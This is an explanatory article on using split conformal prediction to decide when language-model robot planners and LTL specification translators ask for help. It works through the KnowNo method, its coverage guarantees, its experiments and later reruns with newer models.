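# Conformal prediction for deciding when language-model robot planners and specification translators ask for help

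## What conformal prediction guarantees, and how a robot uses it to decide when to ask

A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can pick a bowl or ask which one the person means. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making that choice at an error rate the user sets beforehand. Engineers collect scenarios the robot may face, each consisting of its surroundings, a command and what the person wants. They know the right answer in each scenario, so they record the language model's confidence in that answer and use these values to set a cut-off. When the robot gets a new command, it keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

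Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought it to language-model planning with KnowNo, a planner that picks the next step from a short list of options. The paper uses the bowl command as its example.

### Planners, translators and their confidence

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, often a word or part of one. A language-model planner uses such a program to choose a robot's next step. The model receives a list of the objects that the camera has detected, the person's command and a few solved examples, and it continues this text with a step such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". Separate control software turns that sentence into arm movements. Some planners write robot code instead of sentences. In both cases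 the model has no information beyond its input text, and in the case of the two bowls that text does not contain the answer.

A specification translator also starts from a command, but it outputs a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for tasks that unfold over time. Planning software can search for a motion that satisfies a formula and check the result exactly, which it cannot do with an English sentence. But if the command is mistranslated, the robot may satisfy the formula perfectly and still carry out the wrong mission.

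An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each time step, such as "the robot is in kitchen 2". It joins them with the ordinary logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with operators that refer to time. Take the command "put the plastic bowl in the microwave, keep the microwave door shut until you are holding the bowl, and never go near the stove". Let m stand for "the plastic bowl is in the microwave", d for "the microwave door is open", h for "the robot is holding the plastic bowl" and s for "the robot is near the stove". The formula is then

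◇m ∧ (¬d U h) ∧ □¬s

The first part requires the bowl to be in the microwave at some step, the second requires the door to be shut at every step before the robot first holds the bowl, and the last requires the robot to stay away from the stove throughout. The table gives the exact conditions and a fourth operator that this command does not need. Many papers write F, G and X for ◇, □ and ○.

| Formula | Read as | True at the current step when |
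|---|---|---|
| ◇p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
| □p | always p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one |
| ○p | next p | p holds at the following step |

One wrong symbol can change the mission. Replacing □¬s with ◇¬s means the robot has to be away from the stove only at one moment, instead of throughout the mission. The formula ◇h ∧ ◇m sets no order between picking up the bowl and having it in the microwave, while ◇(h ∧ ◇m) requires the robot to have the bowl in hand at some step and the bowl to be in the microwave at that step or a later one. The short command about "the bowl" has two candidate formulas, ◇m for the plastic bowl and ◇m′ for the metal one, so a translator faces the same choice as a planner.

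Robot planners and specification translators both use a language model that assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives a probability for the whole sentence. This product is a poor measure of confidence in a plan, and so a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help. Every extra token multiplies in another factor below 1, so long sentences score low whatever they mean. Different wordings of the same plan also split its probability between them. For example, "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" each get only part of the probability, although a robot would do the same thing in both cases.

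KnowNo avoids the length problem by listing the candidate plans under letters and reading off the probability of each letter, but Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E and against A and B. More generally, a model's output probabilities are only estimates of how likely each answer is, and nothing guarantees that they are accurate, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. A stated confidence of 0.9 may go with a success rate of 90% or of 60%. The evidence on GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and later models may well do better, but a robot's builders have to measure how much better on that robot's own commands. Conformal prediction is one way to turn that measurement into a rule for action.

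### The recipe

Split conformal prediction uses a model's confidence on solved cases to set a cut-off, without changing the model. It is called "split" because these cases are kept separate from the examples used to train the model or write its prompt. (An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both purposes, but it requires retraining the model for every candidate answer, which rules it out for large language models.) The user first picks an error rate ε. The target coverage, the rate at which prediction sets should contain the correct option, is then 1 − ε.

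1. Collect N scenarios with known correct answers. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each scenario a nonconformity score, here 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score marks a case in which the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new command, keep every option with confidence at least 1 − q̂. The options that remain form the prediction set.

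Suppose N is 9 and the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the rank in step 3 is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.60, so q̂ = 0.60 and an option needs a confidence of at least 0.40.

For the bowl command, the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.42 to the metal one. Both pass the 0.40 threshold, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given 0.90 to the plastic bowl and 0.04 to the metal one. The prediction set would then be a singleton, meaning it has exactly one option, and the robot would act. When the model can barely interpret a command, the best option might get only 0.35. The set is then empty, and the recipe alone does not determine what the robot should do.

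A stricter target makes the robot ask more often. With the same nine scores, setting ε = 0.1 moves the threshold to the ninth score, 0.85, so an option needs a confidence of only 0.15 to enter the set. At ε = 0.05 the rank is ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score, so by convention q̂ is infinite and every option enters every set. A 95% target needs at least nineteen examples to give a finite threshold.

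### Why the coverage holds

The proof is based on ranking the scores. Suppose we knew the correct answer for the new command and scored it like the N others, giving N + 1 scores. If no two scores are equal and every ordering of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(N+1).

In the example, the nine calibration scores mark off ten intervals, and the new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eight of these intervals lie below q̂ = 0.60. The correct option enters the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than q̂, so coverage is 8/10, or 80%. In general, if k is the rank in step 3, coverage is k/(N+1). Because k is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − ε and exceeds it by less than 1/(N+1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos,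 Barber and Bates, 2024) extends this argument to tied scores, which can raise coverage above this range but cannot lower it below 1 − ε.

The recipe uses N + 1 because the new scenario is ranked along with the N calibration scenarios. With 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, the recipe gives the 341st smallest score and coverage of 341/401, just over 85%. Taking 85% of 400 instead would give the 340th score and coverage of 340/401, or 84.8%, slightly below the target.

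This count does not depend on the quality of the model. Even if the model's confidences were random noise, coverage would still hold, but the sets would be useless. With five options and a target of 80%, each option would pass about 80% of the time, so the average set would hold four of the five. A bad model therefore makes the robot ask constantly. If the confidences equalled the true probabilities, the procedure would produce the smallest average sets of any method with the same coverage. Ren and colleagues rely on this older statistical result for their claim that KnowNo keeps human help low. That claim is much less secure than the coverage guarantee, because it assumes that the model's confidences are accurate, and a language model's may not be.

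The count assumes that all orderings are equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and deployment scenarios does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the proof does not require independence. For example, if an engineer shuffles a fixed list of 500 recorded commands, calibrates on the first 400 and tests on the other 100, the commands are exchangeable but not independent, because each one drawn is no longer available for later positions. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states as its first lemma that exchangeable scenarios also give exchangeable scores, provided that the scoring rule does not depend on the order of the scenarios it scores.

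Builders can break this condition without noticing. If they calibrate in an office kitchen and deploy in family homes, coverage can fall. A less obvious mistake is to reuse the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an analyst who compares two models on the calibration data, keeps the one with the lower error, and then sets its threshold from the same data. The guarantee no longer applies, even if the scenarios are perfectly exchangeable, because the calibration cases helped choose the model and the new case did not. The same problem arises when choosing between two prompts for a language model, so builders who want to tune a prompt need an additional batch of solved scenarios.

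### One calibration set and the average over many

The 80% in the worked example is an average over both the random draw of the nine calibration scenarios and the random draw of the next command. A robot's builders usually collect one calibration set and then use its threshold for thousands of commands. If their nine scenarios happened to be too easy, q̂ is too low, and the robot will fall short of 80% for as long as it uses that threshold.

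If the draws are independent, this risk can be calculated exactly. Each score has a percentile among the scores of all scenarios the robot could meet. If scores vary continuously, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true coverage of a threshold is its percentile. The coverage from one calibration set is therefore distributed like the k-th smallest of N independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, which follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k.

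In the worked example, the true coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is the intended 0.8, but the distribution is wide. There is a 44% chance that the nine scenarios give a true coverage below 80%, and a 7% chance that it is below 60%.

The remedy is to calibrate at a stricter error rate, ε̂, than the one the user wants. Ren and colleagues state that, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage for the set actually collected is at least the δ-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v. Here δ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration set, and v is (N + 1)ε̂ rounded down. They use N = 400 and δ = 0.01, which gives 99% confidence.

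True coverage falls below the 85% target exactly when at most v − 1 of the 400 calibration scores land among the worst 15% of all possible scores. On average, 60 will. The chance that 43 or fewer do is 0.84%, which is within the permitted 1%, but the chance that 44 or fewer do is 1.25%. So v can be at most 44, and ε̂ is 44/401, or about 0.11. The threshold becomes the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which raises average coverage from 85% to 89%. The higher average is needed to be 99% confident that the one calibration set available gives at least 85% coverage. Calibrating at 0.15 would have left a 48% chance of coverage below 85%, though in 99 cases out of 100 it would still be at least about 81%.

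The more scenarios the builders label, the closer to the target error rate they can calibrate. With 100 scenarios, the same 85% target at the same 99% confidence requires calibration at about 0.07, and with 2,000 at about 0.13. The binomial form of this calculation goes back to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The paper also gives a simpler rule, which subtracts √(−ln δ / 2N) from the target error rate. For 400 scenarios the rule subtracts 0.076, so the builders would calibrate at 0.074 and the robot would ask for help more often than necessary.

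The guarantee for a single calibration set needs more than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that it holds only if the distribution of the calibration scores approaches the population distribution as N grows, which independent draws ensure but exchangeable draws may not. Statisticians are still refining such results, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes coverage for a given calibration set as an increasingly popular line of work.

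The 99% confidence describes how often the calibration procedure succeeds across different calibration sets. If a hundred teams each labeled 400 scenarios of their own, about 99 would get a robot with at least 85% coverage, but no team could tell from its own calibration scores whether its robot fell below that level.

### Easy commands can hide hard ones

Coverage is also an average over commands, and a larger calibration set does not change that. Suppose half of a robot's commands are clear and half are ambiguous. If coverage is 95% on the clear ones and 65% on the ambiguous ones, it is 80% overall, which satisfies an 80% guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this average from conditional coverage, a stronger property that requires the target rate for each input separately. The score in the recipe above makes the problem worse for hard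 cases, where a robot most needs to ask. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this score tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy groups too often.

No method can fix this completely without further assumptions. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees coverage of 1 − ε for every input under any distribution, then for inputs that never recur exactly, it must include each possible answer in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. With five options and ε = 0.15, the set for such an input would contain at least 4.25 options on average, so the robot would ask about nearly everything.

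The builders can get a weaker guarantee by sorting scenarios into a few groups, for instance by the kind of ambiguity, and computing a separate threshold from the calibration scenarios in each. The rank argument then holds within each group. But splitting 400 scenarios into four equal groups leaves 100 for each threshold, so each threshold needs a larger safety margin.

### When the robot asks

KnowNo asks for help unless the prediction set contains exactly one plan. Ren and colleagues use this rule to derive a guarantee on plan success, the rate at which the robot ends up with the right plan. If the set contains only the correct plan, the robot picks it unaided. If the set contains the correct plan among others, the person points it out. The choice can go wrong only when the correct plan is missing from the set, and calibration limits the rate of this to ε. Plan success is therefore at least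 as high as coverage, provided the person answers correctly. The right plan here means the one the person wanted, so the guarantee does not prevent damage to the microwave if the person wanted the metal bowl put in it.

Coverage also assumes that the correct plan is among the candidates. If the model lists four plans and all are wrong, no threshold can add a correct one. KnowNo handles this by adding a "not listed here" option, which counts as the correct answer in that case.

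The algorithm in the paper asks unless the set contains exactly one option, so it also asks when the set is empty. The project page of the same name, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), describes "not a singleton" as meaning more than one option, which leaves out the empty set. The difference is large when the required confidence is above 0.5, because confidences over a list of options add up to 1 and no two options can both pass. In the worked example, ε = 0.4 puts the threshold at the sixth score, 0.35, and the required confidence at 0.65. The bowl command, with confidences of 0.48 and 0.42, now gives an empty set. At that setting, only an empty set can signal doubt, so a rule that asks only about sets of two or more would never ask.

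Some versions of conformal prediction avoid empty sets. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one that ranks the options by confidence and always keeps at least the top one. This is harmless for a classifier, since adding an option can never lower coverage. It is riskier for a robot that acts on singletons. The command whose best option reached 0.35 would produce a singleton instead of an empty set, so the robot would act without asking in one of the cases where the model was least confident. Asking when the set is empty is safer, although the robot then has no shortlist to offer and must give the person the whole list or ask an open question.

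Calibration ensures that the robot acts unaided and wrongly on at most a share ε of all commands. Its error rate among only the commands it handles unaided can be higher. Suppose the guarantee is 80% and the robot receives 100 commands. On 60 of them, the prediction set has two options, including the correct one, and the robot asks for help. On the other 40, the set is a singleton and the robot acts on it, wrongly in 20 cases. Coverage is 80%, as guaranteed, but half of the robot's unaided choices are wrong.

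## KnowNo: choosing one next step from a list of options

KnowNo applies this method to a single decision. Given a command and a list of the objects in front of it, the robot must choose its next step. A language model can phrase that step in many ways, but conformal prediction requires a short list of options with one confidence for each. Ren and colleagues get this list by querying the model twice.

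### Two prompts and five letters

Suppose a kitchen counter holds a Coke, a bottle of unsweetened tea and a Pepsi, and the person says "Put the Coke in the drawer please". The first prompt describes the kitchen, gives four possible next steps for each of a few other scenarios, and ends with this scenario. The model then writes four steps for it. The example steps differ in meaning, not just wording, which makes the model less likely to list the same plan twice. Here it wrote "pick up the coke", one version that adds putting it in the top drawer, another that adds putting it in the bottom drawer, and "pick up the pepsi".

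A program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and letters them A to E. Ren and colleagues call the added option E, although the shuffle can give it any letter. The second prompt contains the scenario, the five options and a request for the letter of the correct one, but no solved examples. KnowNo uses the next-token probabilities of the five letters as the confidences.

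The letters solve the length problem of whole-sentence probabilities because each letter is one token. To measure how much this matters, Ren and colleagues kept the option lists from a simulated tabletop task and changed only the score. One variant used the probability of the whole sentence, and the other used perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the robot asked for help, at a target of 85%.

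| Kind of ambiguity | Variance in option length | Letters | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Conformal prediction maintains coverage under any of these scores, so a poor score leads to extra questions. Sentence scores did worst on numeric commands such as "a handful of receptacles", where one option names two bowls and another names three. If the model gives each of the three additional words in the longer option ("and green bowl") a probability of 0.9, they lower that option's score by 27%. The average prediction set for numeric commands held 4.06 of the five options with sentence scores, compared with 2.17 with letter scores.

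Perplexity corrects for length but did no better than the raw product, so length cannot be the whole problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice question also makes the model's confidences more accurate. One likely reason is that averaging over a sentence mixes the few words that distinguish the options with many that are predictable in all of them.

### What option E does

The prompt for the Coke task describes a top drawer and a middle drawer, but the model wrote "bottom drawer" in its list of options. If the person wants the middle drawer, none of the four steps is right.

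Without option E, such a scenario would have no correct answer to score. If the engineers dropped it from the calibration set, the set would contain only scenarios in which the model had written a good list. The robot will also meet scenarios in which the model writes a bad one, so the calibration and deployment scenarios would no longer be exchangeable. With option E, the engineers can keep the scenario and score the model's confidence in E.

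At deployment, E may pass the threshold together with other options. The robot then asks, and the person can name a step that is not on the list. KnowNo's rule is to execute the plan in any set with a single option, but E does not name a plan, so if the set contains only E, the robot has to ask an open question too.

Option E keeps the guarantee valid however bad the lists are, but it doesn't improve them. A model that never wrote a correct step could still reach 85% plan success if it reliably assigned high confidence to E and the person dictated every step.

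### From coverage to plan success

Proposition 1 in the KnowNo paper concerns a robot that plans once per scenario, builds prediction sets at coverage level 1 − ε, and asks for help whenever a set does not contain exactly one option. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios. The proof assumes that calibration and deployment scenarios are drawn independently from the same distribution, that each has exactly one correct option, and that the person answers accurately. It also assumes that the robot can carry out the step it chooses, so the result guarantees only that the plan succeeds.

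The coverage guarantee also guarantees plan success, because the choice can go wrong only when the set omits the correct option. This happens in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. In those scenarios, the robot either executes the set's only option, which is wrong, or asks the person to choose among options that are all wrong, and the person halts it.

The bound therefore combines two outcomes that differ greatly in practice. Either the person halts the robot before it does anything wrong, or the robot acts wrongly. Empty sets count as halts. If plan success is 85% and the person halts the robot in 5% of scenarios, the robot acts wrongly in the remaining 10%.

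Many commands have more than one acceptable option. If a Coke and a Pepsi are on the counter, either satisfies "Bring me a cola." Ren and colleagues then treat the acceptable option with the highest confidence as the correct one, both in calibration and in the proof, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The set then contains at least one acceptable option at the target rate. If it contains only the Pepsi, the robot can act without asking the person to choose between drinks when they have no preference.

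### When the sets are as small as possible

Proposition 1 also includes the claim that accurate confidences give the smallest average sets. Each option the robot adds makes a set larger by one and raises coverage by the probability of that option. The robot therefore keeps the average set smallest by adding the most probable options first, across all commands, until average coverage reaches the target. This is the same as applying one threshold to every command.

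Suppose a robot receives two commands equally often. The first has options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The target coverage is 85%. Including only the 0.9 and 0.5 options gives an average coverage of 70%. Adding the 0.3 option raises it to 85%, with one option for the first command and two for the second, or 1.5 on average.

A more obvious method is to add up probabilities separately for each command until the sum exceeds 0.85. It also keeps one option for the first command, but it needs all three for the second, because 0.5 and 0.3 make only 0.8. The average set has two options and coverage is 95%. Ren and colleagues use this method as their main baseline and call it Simple Set. A single threshold gives smaller sets, but the second command gets only 80% coverage, and higher coverage on the easier first command makes up the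 difference.

Ren and colleagues argue that a language model's confidences may be close to the true probabilities, because its training rewards accurate next-token probabilities. But those probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, which may not match what a person wants.

Smaller sets also don't necessarily mean fewer questions. The robot asks one question whether the set has two options or five, so a method that aimed for as many single-option sets as possible might produce a few very large sets as a tradeoff. Ren and colleagues leave such a method to future work.

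### The tabletop simulation

The first experiment runs in PyBullet, a physics simulator. A robot arm faces three blocks and three bowls in different colours and receives a command with one of three kinds of ambiguity. Attribute commands use an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Numeric commands say "a few blocks" where the person means two or three. Spatial commands say "next to" when the person has one particular side in mind. The language model was Google's PaLM-2L. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, which takes about an hour and a half of labelling for a single-step task, and ran 200 trials of each method in each setting. They compared KnowNo with five alternatives:

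- Simple Set adds up the letter confidences, from the highest down, until they exceed the target.
- Ensemble Set does the same with different scores. It queries the model 20 times with randomly chosen examples in the prompt and counts how often each letter comes out.
- Prompt Set has the model write the prediction set itself, for example "A, C".
- Binary has the model propose one step and label it "Certain" or "Uncertain".
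- No Help always executes the option with the highest confidence.

KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not reach it consistently, because they have no way to correct inaccurate confidences. Prompt Set, Binary and No Help, which offer no way to set an error rate, were further off. The baselines fell further from the target as the commands became more ambiguous, and on spatial commands Prompt Set succeeded in only 35% of trials. That gap is too large to be chance, but small gaps could be, since a method with a true success rate of 85% will often score anywhere from 80% to 90% in 200 trials.

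A robot can reach almost any success rate by asking for help constantly, so it is more informative to compare how often methods ask at the same success rate. Ren and colleagues made this comparison by varying the error rate from 0.25 down to 0.01 for KnowNo and from 0.6 down to 0.01 for Simple Set and Ensemble Set. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set at the same success rate, although both start from the same letter confidences. Its advantage grew as commands became more ambiguous. The largest reduction in help was 24%, reached at some success levels, and the typical reduction was smaller.

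Ensemble Set did well when the user tolerated more errors, but its success rate could not rise above a certain level, however strict the target. This was because in some scenarios none of the 20 prompts led the model to the correct option, which therefore scored zero. The method also takes 20 times as much computation. Binary was competitive at some success levels, but it does not let the user choose the level.

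### Robots in a kitchen and at a table

Ren and colleagues then tested KnowNo on a real robot, an arm on a mobile base in an office kitchen. Three objects stand on the counter, with drawers, waste bins, a microwave and a portable stove nearby. Some commands are clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some leave open which drawer the person means, and some have several acceptable answers. Others are unsafe if the robot picks the wrong object, or contain a pronoun that only common sense can resolve, such as "it is rotten" after the person mentions an apple and a bottle of water.

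To compare the methods at equal success, Ren and colleagues searched in simulation for the nominal error rate at which Simple Set matched KnowNo's plan success. That rate was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for KnowNo. Simple Set can therefore reach a chosen success rate, but only after someone tunes it on scenarios with known answers, and the result has no guarantee. The table also includes two other language models, which Ren and colleagues tested without the physical robot.

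| Method | Language model | Plan success | Average set size | Scenarios with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help | PaLM-2L | 0.62 | – | 0% |
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 2.50 | 86% |

KnowNo asked for help in about 67 of every 100 scenarios, 14 fewer than Simple Set. This raised plan success by 25 percentage points compared with never asking, so roughly 42 of the 67 questions did not turn a failure into a success. In some of these cases the model's first choice would have been right anyway, and in others the prediction set lacked the correct step.

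KnowNo also did the opposite and failed to ask for help when an instruction was ambiguous. In one trial, a Sprite and a Coke were on the counter, and the person said "Put the soda in the drawer" without specifying which soda or which drawer. KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person wanted that, so the trial counts as a success without help. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to the language model's bias towards the top drawer. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the same set would have led to an error. The guarantee allows such errors at a rate of up to ε, and a high success rate does not mean that the robot detected every ambiguity.

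In a smaller test, two robot arms share a table and neither can reach all of it, so a command such as "pass me the mango" may not specify which arm should move. Ren and colleagues made every command in this test ambiguous. At the 85% target, KnowNo reached 84% plan success and asked for help in 92% of scenarios. On the physical arms, it succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. Calibration could not prevent many questions here because nearly every command needed clarification.

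### Changing the language model

Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L produced clearly smaller sets but no fewer questions. It mostly eliminated sets of three and four options, but the robot still has to ask when two options remain. A shorter list helps the person somewhat, but average set size alone would overstate the improvement.

GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E. Because the program shuffles the options, an option's letter carries no information about what the person wants, so this bias only adds noise to the confidences. Plan success still stayed above the target, at 0.87, but the share of scenarios in which the robot asked a question rose to 86%. We would expect this from a worse model, given the coverage argument, but only if the builders calibrate with the model they deploy, so a threshold from PaLM-2L would have carried no guarantee for GPT-3.5.

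### Reruns with later models

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and later results do not fully match the pattern. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) ran KnowNo with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a version of the kitchen task with more safety-critical commands. They used 400 calibration scenarios, 200 test scenarios and a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo reached 84.5% success, so coverage held within sampling error. But the robot asked for help in 77.5% of all scenarios and in 51.3% of those with an unambiguous command. When its prediction set contained only one option, that option was wrong 35.3% of the time.

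With the same model, Prompt Set reached 82.5% success. It asked for help in 63% of scenarios, but in only 3.8% of the unambiguous ones. It was the weakest method in 2023, which now looks more like a limitation of PaLM-2L than of prompting. GPT-4 Turbo could write a sensible set when prompted for one, although its letter probabilities were still a crude guide. Prompt Set still gives the user no way to choose the success rate. If 82.5% is too low, the user can only rewrite the prompt and test again.

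Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) repeated the kitchen experiment in *AmbiK*, using KnowNo's 300 tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo and a target of 80%. They measured 79% success and reported a help rate of 85% of tasks in one part of the paper and 80% in another. These figures broadly agree with the original result for GPT-3.5.

They then tested KnowNo on their own collection of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous and an unambiguous version, and the results were very different. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked for help, even when a command left open which of several mugs the person wanted. The calibrated q̂ rounded to 1.00 for both models. By KnowNo's recipe, the model must have given the correct answer a confidence of 0.005 or less in about a fifth of the 100 calibration tasks. An option then needed almost no confidence to enter the set, yet no set contained two options.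 Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the models put nearly all of the probability on one letter. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the robot asked for help in about half of the tasks, whether the command was ambiguous or not.

These results do not refute the coverage theorem, because Ivanova and colleagues do not report how often the sets contained the correct option. The closest measure they report is the share of the intended action's keywords that appear in the set. For GPT-3.5, this was 28% on unambiguous tasks and 6% on tasks that depend on the person's preferences. These low shares suggest that the correct action was often missing from the set, either because the model had not listed it or because the model had given it almost no confidence. The tasks are also harder than KnowNo's, since scenes have about 23 objects instead of three or four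 and plans average seven steps.

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of KnowNo on a model from 2025 or 2026, but the method is still in use. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a procedure for fine-tuning robot planners, poses each step of a plan as a multiple-choice question and keeps the actions whose confidence exceeds 1 − q̂. Many current models do not disclose token probabilities, which makes a rerun harder. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. Only Gemma 4 without reasoning returned probabilities that KnowNo could use.

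Derner therefore replaced the letter probabilities with votes. The model classified each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and Derner applied KnowNo's set rule to each label's share of the votes. This tests the rule on types of command, not candidate plans. The votes measured confidence only coarsely. Depending on the model and the reasoning setting, all ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, so most confidences were 0 or 1, with few values in between for a threshold to separate.

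The set rule still let through none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Derner gave each decision a penalty, with 1 for a needless question about a clear instruction and 20 for executing an unsafe one. On household instructions, the set rule's average penalty was 0.40 per instruction. Derner's method, which adds the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk to the votes, averaged 0.28. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 without reasoning. On instructions for a factory cell and a delivery robot, which were not used to calibrate either method, the average penalties were almost the same, 0.053 and 0.052.

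## KnowNo over several steps: one threshold for a whole plan

Suppose a robot arm has to sort a carrot, a mango and a donut onto two plates, blue for food a person likes and green for food they dislike. It plans one move at a time, and the prompt for each move includes the moves already made. The builders want a single guarantee for the whole job, that all three items end up on the right plates in at least 1 − ε of scenarios.

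### Why calibrating single steps fails

The rank argument does not justify pooling the steps of all calibration scenarios into one list of scores and taking the threshold from that list. It requires exchangeable scores, and steps from the same scenario share a person, a set of items and a history. Ren and colleagues add that the robot's move at one step changes which prompts it receives later. If it puts the carrot on the wrong plate, its second prompt differs from the one it would otherwise have received.

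Even correct coverage at each step would not guarantee the same coverage for the whole plan. If five steps each have 85% coverage and their errors are independent, all five sets contain the right option in only 44% of scenarios (0.85⁵). The figure can be as low as 25% if no two errors ever fall in the same scenario, or as high as 85% if they always occur together. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly report that a software agent's confidence can be accurate at every step but inaccurate for the whole run. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, they found that errors at different steps were related, so multiplying the step rates together can also give the wrong figure.

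### Splitting the error rate

The simplest fix is to divide ε by the number of steps. With five steps and ε = 0.15, each step gets 0.03. The chance that at least one of five errors occurs is never more than the sum of their individual chances, so the plan fails with probability at most 0.15 however the errors are related. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that used this method to predict movements such as a pedestrian's path. Engineers collect whole trajectories and calibrate each time step separately. The trajectories are exchangeable with one another, even though the time steps within them are not.

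Cleaveland and colleagues object that the method is too conservative. How conservative it is depends on whether errors at different steps tend to occur in the same scenarios. If the errors are independent, 97% coverage at each of five steps gives 86% coverage for the whole plan, just above the 85% target. If they all fall in the same few hard scenarios, the whole plan has 97% coverage, and the robot asks many questions that it didn't need to ask to meet the target.

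Small error rates also make poor use of the calibration data. With 400 scenarios and 99% confidence, the threshold for a step with an error rate of 0.03 would be the 396th smallest score. Only four scores would lie above it, so a few unusual scenarios would largely determine how often the robot asks for help.

### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

KnowNo treats the whole sequence of steps as one data point. Let xₜ be the prompt at step t, yₜ the correct option and f(xₜ, yₜ) the model's confidence in it. The confidence for the sequence is the lowest of these values:

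F = min { f(x₁, y₁), …, f(x_T, y_T) }

The nonconformity score is 1 − F, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Independently drawn scenarios give independent sequences, so the rank argument holds no matter how strongly the steps within a sequence depend on each other. The multi-step version requires more labelling, about four hours for 400 scenarios.

The threshold q̂ defines a set of whole plans, namely every sequence of options whose lowest confidence is at least 1 − q̂. The robot can't construct that set at the start, because it sees the second prompt only after its first move. Instead it applies the same cut-off to the options at each step. Ren and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree, and the proof is short. The lowest of several numbers is at least 1 − q̂ exactly when every one of them is. So a plan belongs to the set of whole plans exactly when each of its options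 belongs to the prediction set for its step. If Cₜ is the prediction set at step t, the set of whole plans is therefore

C = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_T

which means every combination of one option from each step's set.

If the score were the product of the confidences, the robot could not tell which options pass at the first step, because that would depend on confidences at later steps, which it does not have yet. The product might otherwise seem a more natural score, since it would be the probability of the whole plan if the confidences were accurate.

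Using the minimum avoids this problem but weakens another part of the result. In Proposition 2, the multi-step version of their guarantee, Ren and colleagues again claim that accurate confidences give the smallest average sets. This held for a single step because the threshold admitted the most probable options first, but ranking plans by their lowest confidence can differ from ranking them by probability. A two-step plan with confidences of 0.5 and 0.5 has a 25% chance of being right, and one with 0.9 and 0.45 has a 40.5% chance, yet the first ranks higher because its minimum is larger. Accurate confidences at each step are therefore not enough to make the sets as small as possible, though the coverage guarantee still holds.

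One threshold saves few questions compared with splitting ε if errors are independent and equally common at every step. Reaching 85% coverage over five steps then requires about 96.8% coverage at each step, while splitting requires 97%. One threshold saves more when errors cluster in the same scenarios, because the sequence scores reflect the clustering and the threshold can be less strict.

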